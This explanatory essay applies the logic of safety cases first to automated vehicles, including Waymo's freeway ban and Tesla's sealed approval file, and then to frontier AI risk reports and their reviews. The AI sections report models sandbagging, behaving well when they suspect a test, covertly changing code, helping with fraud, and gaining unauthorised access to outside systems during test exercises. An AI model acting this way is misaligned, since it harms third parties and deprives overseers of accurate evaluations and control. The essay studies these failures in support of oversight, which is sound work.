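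*Scenario tests* address that kind of question directly. The EU regulation divides scenarios into ordinary traffic, critical situations such as very unlikely events or heavy rain, and component failures. A pass supports the claim that the car can handle that scenario at the speeds and in the conditions tested. The claim that the list of scenarios is complete remains a sideclaim, like the completeness of the plant's hazard list. That claim is easier to defend for a car park than for a city. In March 2026 the EU began to lift its limit on production numbers, starting with automated valet parking, and added requirements for validation through selected scenarios. According to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, the official reasons were mainly that the technology was ready and that other rules now allowed it.

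*Simulation* lets developers run a scenario millions of times with small changes. As with the plant's tests, the simulator must match the real world. Developers can check this by recreating recorded drives and comparing the simulated car's behaviour with the real car's. But a simulated road closure contains only the cones, signs and vehicles that somebody thought to model, so a million successful runs may not reduce doubt about an unusual closure. The draft that Sidley describes allows the authorities to ask for demonstrations or additional tests.

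Road miles are the most direct evidence of how often the cars crash. They support a claim about the average crash rate across the roads, weather and software versions covered by those miles, but they don't establish how the cars will perform under other conditions or with other software.

*Incident reports* can refute a claim that all the other evidence supported. A single report of a car driving into a closure shows that the cars do not always respect closures. Reports cannot give a rate without the number of miles driven or closures encountered, and they miss events that nobody noticed. NHTSA collects reports on both automated driving and driver assistance, and its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sets out a proposal to continue doing so with changes.

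Near misses are more common than crashes, so they could give an earlier warning. Research that the European Commission presented to the UN working group used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, a measure of the distance to the vehicle ahead would rate the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. Automated cars may crash in different ways from human drivers, so researchers would have to repeat the analysis with automated fleets. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as still conceptual rather than operational, although the new rules rely on it heavily.

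Some newer cars use one AI model for the whole task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. In October 2026 Japan told the working group that such models make it hard to see how the car reached a decision, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the root cause of an accident. Using a single model also limits component analysis, because the driving software no longer divides into parts that engineers can examine separately. Incident reports become less useful too, because a company that cannot find the cause of an incident will struggle to show that it has removed that cause. The working group has put these systems on its agenda for the next phase, which runs until 2029.

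### Waymo's mileage and the freeway ban

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans", Fortune, November 2026).

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets.

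The crash figure is compatible with the reason for the ban, because a car that enters a closure and hits nothing does not add to the count of injury crashes, even if it alarms road workers. The mileage supports the claim that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but their entry into a closure shows that they do not reliably recognise closed roads. A safety case under the UN rules would need to address both points, since the rules require a car to obey traffic law as well as avoid collisions.

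Automated vehicles can also have a good average safety record but do poorly on one type of road. Suppose that 5 of the 100 injury crashes human drivers would have had were on freeways, and that Waymo's cars also had 5 there. The other 13 of Waymo's 18 crashes would then be on other roads, where human drivers would have had 95. Injury crashes would be 86% lower on those roads and no lower on freeways, but the overall reduction would still be 82%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assessor should ask for separate results for each type of road before extending approval to a new one.

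Rare situations are harder still. If a car meets a confusing kind of closure once in 10 million miles, the fleet would have met it about 27 times in 270 million miles. Even if the cars mishandled it 5% of the time, there would be a 25% chance that they had not yet done so. Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion. There is a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 1 in 5 chance of recording no more than one. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are much more common.

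Cars that run the same program share its faults, unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately. That may be why several Waymo cars entered the same closure. An unusual event that affected a whole city, such as a power cut that turned off the traffic lights, could cause many cars to make the same mistake within minutes. Years of separate, ordinary journeys provide little evidence about that risk.

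The record ends in June and the closure happened in the autumn, so the software may have changed in between. By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops in "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day" (November 2026). Miles driven before an update are evidence for the safety of the updated version only if there is good reason to believe the update made the car no worse.

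The result also depends on which drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo used human drivers in general, which is close to the test in the EU regulation, but the UN and British standards refer to a careful and competent driver. If such drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's reduction against them would be 64% instead of 82%. Even a considerable error in the benchmark would not remove so large an advantage. Since Waymo produced the analysis, outsiders should check how it chose the comparison group and how it allowed for unreported minor crashes by human drivers.

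On this evidence, California's decision looks reasonable. The state in effect narrowed the claim to exclude the roads where the cars had shown a specific weakness. The cars' strong record on city streets was a reason not to ban them from all roads, but it was not enough to excuse the closure.

### Tesla's supervised system and its sealed safety file

Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is driver assistance, not automated driving. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) deals with such assistance systems, which the UN's new rules for automated driving do not cover.

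The safety claim is therefore about the car and an attentive driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 miles and drivers correct all but 1 in 1,000 of these mistakes. That leaves one uncorrected mistake per million miles. Now suppose the software improves to one mistake in 10,000 miles, but drivers come to trust it and correct only 95% of them. That leaves one uncorrected mistake per 200,000 miles, five times the earlier rate. Evidence about the software alone cannot support the claim, so the safety case also needs good evidence about how the car keeps drivers attentive.

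The Netherlands gave Tesla's assisted-driving system preliminary approval in April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries followed with national approvals (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). The Dutch regulator has asked for approval across the EU. As of 5 December 2026, a committee of member states has discussed the request at two meetings without voting, and its next meeting is on 15 December (Reuters, 2026, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*).

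Officials differ on EU authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology. France will vote in favour, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed Tesla must make safety-related changes before the EU can approve the system.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for the safety file behind the European approval to stay sealed. The company publishes crash statistics in which cars using the system have far fewer collisions per mile than the average American car. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and its mistakes don't count as collisions when an alert driver corrects them in time. The statistics are therefore evidence about supervised driving by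 current users, mostly on American roads.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, opposes both Tesla's system and the process for approving it. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objected that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single country's decision. Its later briefing, *Q&A* (2026), includes a picture of the system exceeding a speed limit. Critics in the United States have concentrated on the driver. Popa reports that, after 43 drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel, a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works.

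The critics' evidence does not show how often these systems fail. Forty-three sleeping drivers show that the monitoring does not always keep people awake, but nobody filmed the drivers who stayed alert. The picture of a car speeding shows only one case. Both are good reasons to look for the relevant tests in the safety file, but outsiders cannot do that.

A regulator who has read the confidential file may be justified in having high confidence in the system's safety, while a member of the public who knows only that the regulator approved the system should have less. The request for secrecy is not strong evidence that the file is weak, because a company with an excellent file would also want to protect its trade secrets.

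How much outsiders can infer from the approvals depends on how the countries reached them. Suppose the Dutch regulator missed a serious flaw and ten other authorities then examined the whole file, each with an independent 20% chance of finding it. The chance that all ten would miss it is about 11%, so their approvals would be about nine times as likely for a sound system as for a flawed one. If the ten just accepted the Dutch decision, their approvals add no evidence that the system is safe. The authorities could show which of these happened by stating what each read and tested.

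Without revealing how its software works, Tesla could also publish the claims in its safety case, the distance driven in each country with each software version, how often drivers had to intervene, and the results of tests in which drivers looked away or closed their eyes. An independent reviewer with access to the raw recordings could then check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the conclusion, including any objections Tesla had not resolved.

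## Safety cases for frontier AI models

A safety case normally covers a "given use in a given setting", which is hard to specify for a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Such a model might write software, answer medical questions or run experiments, and its users keep finding new tasks for it. An automated vehicle also meets more situations than anyone can list, but its task is always driving. Developers of frontier models worry most about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) sabotaging the company that runs it. They have no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate a failure rate.

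### From a proposal to published risk reports

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed that AI developers write safety cases. They grouped the possible arguments by the reason a catastrophe would not happen: the model is unable to cause one, controls around the model would stop it, the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Later that year, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a safety case template for the risk of cyberattacks. An author using the template lists ways an attacker could use the model, picks test tasks that stand in for the steps of each attack, and argues that because the model fails those tasks, it would give an attacker little help. Barrett and colleagues later applied their confidence calculation to cyberattacks as well.

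Companies now publish similar arguments under other names, such as system cards, which come out with new models and mostly report test results. A system card may include an outside evaluation, though not always a very independent one. For the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, the evaluation group METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

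A risk report is closer to a safety case because it argues for a conclusion about the level of risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose, and published it with an internal review and a review by METR.

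Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment in a series of numbered claims, most of which fit the categories from 2024.

| Claim in the August report | Why a catastrophe would not happen |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | The model cannot cause it |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The model would not cause it |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The model would not cause it |
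| Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment | Something would stop the model |
| Threat modelling is sufficient | A sideclaim, like the completeness of a hazard list |

The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its objections could be useful, but its approval would be weak evidence because a misaligned model would also have a reason to approve.

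The risk levels in these reports can be revised upward. According to a blog post on the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also judged that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had been higher in an earlier period than it first thought, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time.

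### Why inability arguments expire

The 2025 pilot report used both kinds of argument about the model itself. It claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially ones needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. Both are claims about what the model cannot do. The report also claimed that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next, which is a claim about what it would do.

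Evaluators can test a model's inability by setting it hard tasks and seeing whether it fails, which is easier than testing claims that depend on a theory of its motives. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed outright with the claim about complex tasks, but only "mostly" with the other two claims.

But this argument holds only while models keep failing. In June 2026, eight months after the pilot report, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That limit and "tens of minutes" concern different kinds of work, but a safety argument that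 depended on "tens of minutes" clearly no longer held. In the same month, METR (2026) noted that AI agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, in tasks that would take people weeks.

An inability argument can also stop holding even if the model stays the same, because it applies only to a particular set of tools and a particular budget. METR's reviewers thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if someone built very expensive tools around it that, for instance, took a vote over 1,000 attempts. They did not think this made the model dangerous.

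Evidence that a model cannot cause harm may depend partly on evidence that it would not deceive its testers, because a model might fail a test on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a British government report, states that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of any doing so spontaneously. Anthropic argued in 2025 that sandbagging would serve few purposes, since a model that seemed unreliable would get less work and fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR disagreed, arguing that a misaligned model might gain by hiding its abilities and waiting for a better chance.

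Claims about what a model would do don't inherently expire in this way, but they may not hold for the model's successor, because new training can change behaviour. They are also much harder to support.

### METR's review of the August report

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

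It is consistent to accept a conclusion and think poorly of the evidence for it. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is capable of causing it, that is misaligned, and that gets past the safeguards. Suppose an assessor gives a 2% chance that the model is capable enough, a 20% chance that a capable model is misaligned, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is

0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002,

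or 1 in 500, although the assessor has considerable doubt about alignment and no faith in the safeguards beyond a coin toss. If the next model is certainly capable enough, the same judgements give 1 in 10. Nobody needs to have discovered anything bad about its alignment for the risk to rise fiftyfold. (These figures are invented and are not METR's.)

Doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk is doubt about the likelihood ratio of a low rating. If the methods would always rate a low risk as low, but would also rate a high risk as low 80% of the time, the ratio is only 1.25. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the risk was low should then become about 92% confident. Nearly all of that confidence comes from other sources, such as the tasks the models still could not do. An assessment that made its readers much more confident than that would fit Rae and Alexander's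 term "probative blindness".

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Because a company with a veto might block the most damaging reviews, outsiders can trust a published review's criticism of the company more than its agreement with the company.

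Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Five days before the review, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's, which bears on the problem of access. The August report had already covered some of the review's criticisms. Among its limitations, it lists the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, change suddenly as they grow, or recognise tests more often than anyone realises.

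METR had much more information for its next review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public could not follow much of the reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping rival developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR had better grounds for its opinion, but everyone else had to take more of that opinion on trust, much as outsiders must with Tesla's sealed file.

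### When a model suspects a test

Evaluators often test a model by putting it in an invented situation where it could misbehave, such as a simulated company whose code it could quietly sabotage. The test works if an unsafe model misbehaves, but a model that recognises the test might behave well until it is over.

Recent models often consider that they might be under evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

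Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a model is safe, and that safe models pass a certain test 99% of the time. If unsafe models pass 20% of the time, confidence after a pass is

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.20) ≈ 95%.

If unsafe models pass 96% of the time, it is

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.96) ≈ 80.5%.

Passing the second test barely raises the assessor's confidence. Reaching 95% would take about 51 independent passes, and repeated passes are unlikely to be independent, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. A failure would still be informative, lowering confidence to about 5% with the better test and to 50% with the worse one.

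The 96% in that calculation is an assumed pass rate for unsafe models, whereas AISI's 96% is how often one model considered that it might be in an evaluation. The two would be close only if unsafe models nearly always behaved well when they suspected a test. A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. A safe model, for instance, could remark that a scenario seems artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. The next table assumes that unsafe models suspect a test 96% of the time and varies how often this makes them behave well. In all other cases they pass 20% of the time, as before.

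| How often suspicion makes an unsafe model behave well | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Confidence in safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 95.2% |
| 1 time in 10 | 28% | 93.5% |
| Half the time | 58% | 87.1% |
| Always | 97% | 80.4% |

So the assessor most needs the figure in the first column, and a count of how often models mention tests does not supply it.

Some evidence suggests that current models don't reliably hide misconduct from their testers. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put frontier models into high-stakes simulations and saw them covertly change code, help users commit fraud and mislabel transcripts to influence later outcomes. But these tests cannot show how many other models or runs passed because the model had recognised the simulation.

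A model could also behave worse if it believes a situation is artificial. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It may have done so because it thought no real people were involved.

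Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the attack rate (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could reflect better alignment or better recognition of tests, and an assessor can't determine which from the rate alone.

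METR (2026) had already raised the general problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, given that a model might know it was being evaluated.

### What would be stronger evidence

Researchers can directly estimate how often unsafe models pass an audit by deliberately training models to have a hidden bad aim, then asking auditors who don't know the aim to find it. This resembles planting faults in the shutdown program to check the test oracle. If auditors miss two out of ten such models, the assessor has a reason to use a pass rate of about 20% for unsafe models, though ten is a small sample. The August report relies partly on Anthropic's experience with such adversarially designed training. The method's weakness is that a model made misaligned on purpose may not hide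 its aims as well as one that became misaligned by accident.

Evaluators can also vary the signs that a model is being tested, as AISI did, and see whether its behavior changes. If the model behaves the same way with and without strong signs of a test, its passing results deserve more weight. A difference would show that these signs affect its behavior.

Tests before release provide only part of the available evidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, also includes monitoring models in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Evidence from real use has the advantage that nobody had to invent the situation. But a search of the records that finds no problems is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of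 about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A second scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is some evidence that the search is sensitive. A search with a 50% chance of catching each one would have caught all four 1 time in 16. But its designers already knew about these four, and it might miss incidents that don't resemble them. Anthropic also used its own model as the reviewer, so a type of misconduct that Claude tends to overlook could go unnoticed by both the model that committed it and the reviewer.

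Another approach is to assume the model is misaligned and test the safeguards against it. A team tries to get harmful actions past the monitors, using the model itself where possible. Interpreting a good result doesn't require knowing the model's motives, but it does require that the team be at least as resourceful as the model. This evidence can therefore also become outdated as capabilities grow.

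Assessments could also cover a whole company at regular intervals. Many of the risks come from models that a developer uses internally, sometimes before release, and a review tied to a launch date can miss those risks. METR piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and considered it more promising than assessing one model at a time.

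### Whether the safety case is the right tool

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was giving a personal view, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Even a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra would rather outside investigators form hypotheses, find creative ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators too.

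In older safety cases, the inference from a clean test log to a failure rate relies on probability theory and a fixed program. No comparable theory supports the equivalent inference for an AI model, from good behaviour in a simulation to good behaviour everywhere else. In Toulmin's terms, the warrant lacks backing, and dividing the argument into more claims does not provide it.

A structured argument can still help investigators decide what to investigate. The pilot report stated which claim Anthropic's evidence of susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) was meant to support. METR's 2025 reviewers could therefore object that this evidence showed almost nothing about the model's reliability on complex tasks. Anthropic made revisions in response to their criticism, and the number of issues listed in the review fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier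 draft to 3 and 9 in the final version. The reviewers also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that a reader would know which results would overturn the conclusion.

An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm. A developer making this argument could name in advance the tasks that would invalidate it if a model completed them, and say what would have to replace it before the next model went into use. Anthropic's pilot report partly did this by defining which later models its conclusion covered. A model outside that scope needs a new argument, even if all the old evidence is still true.
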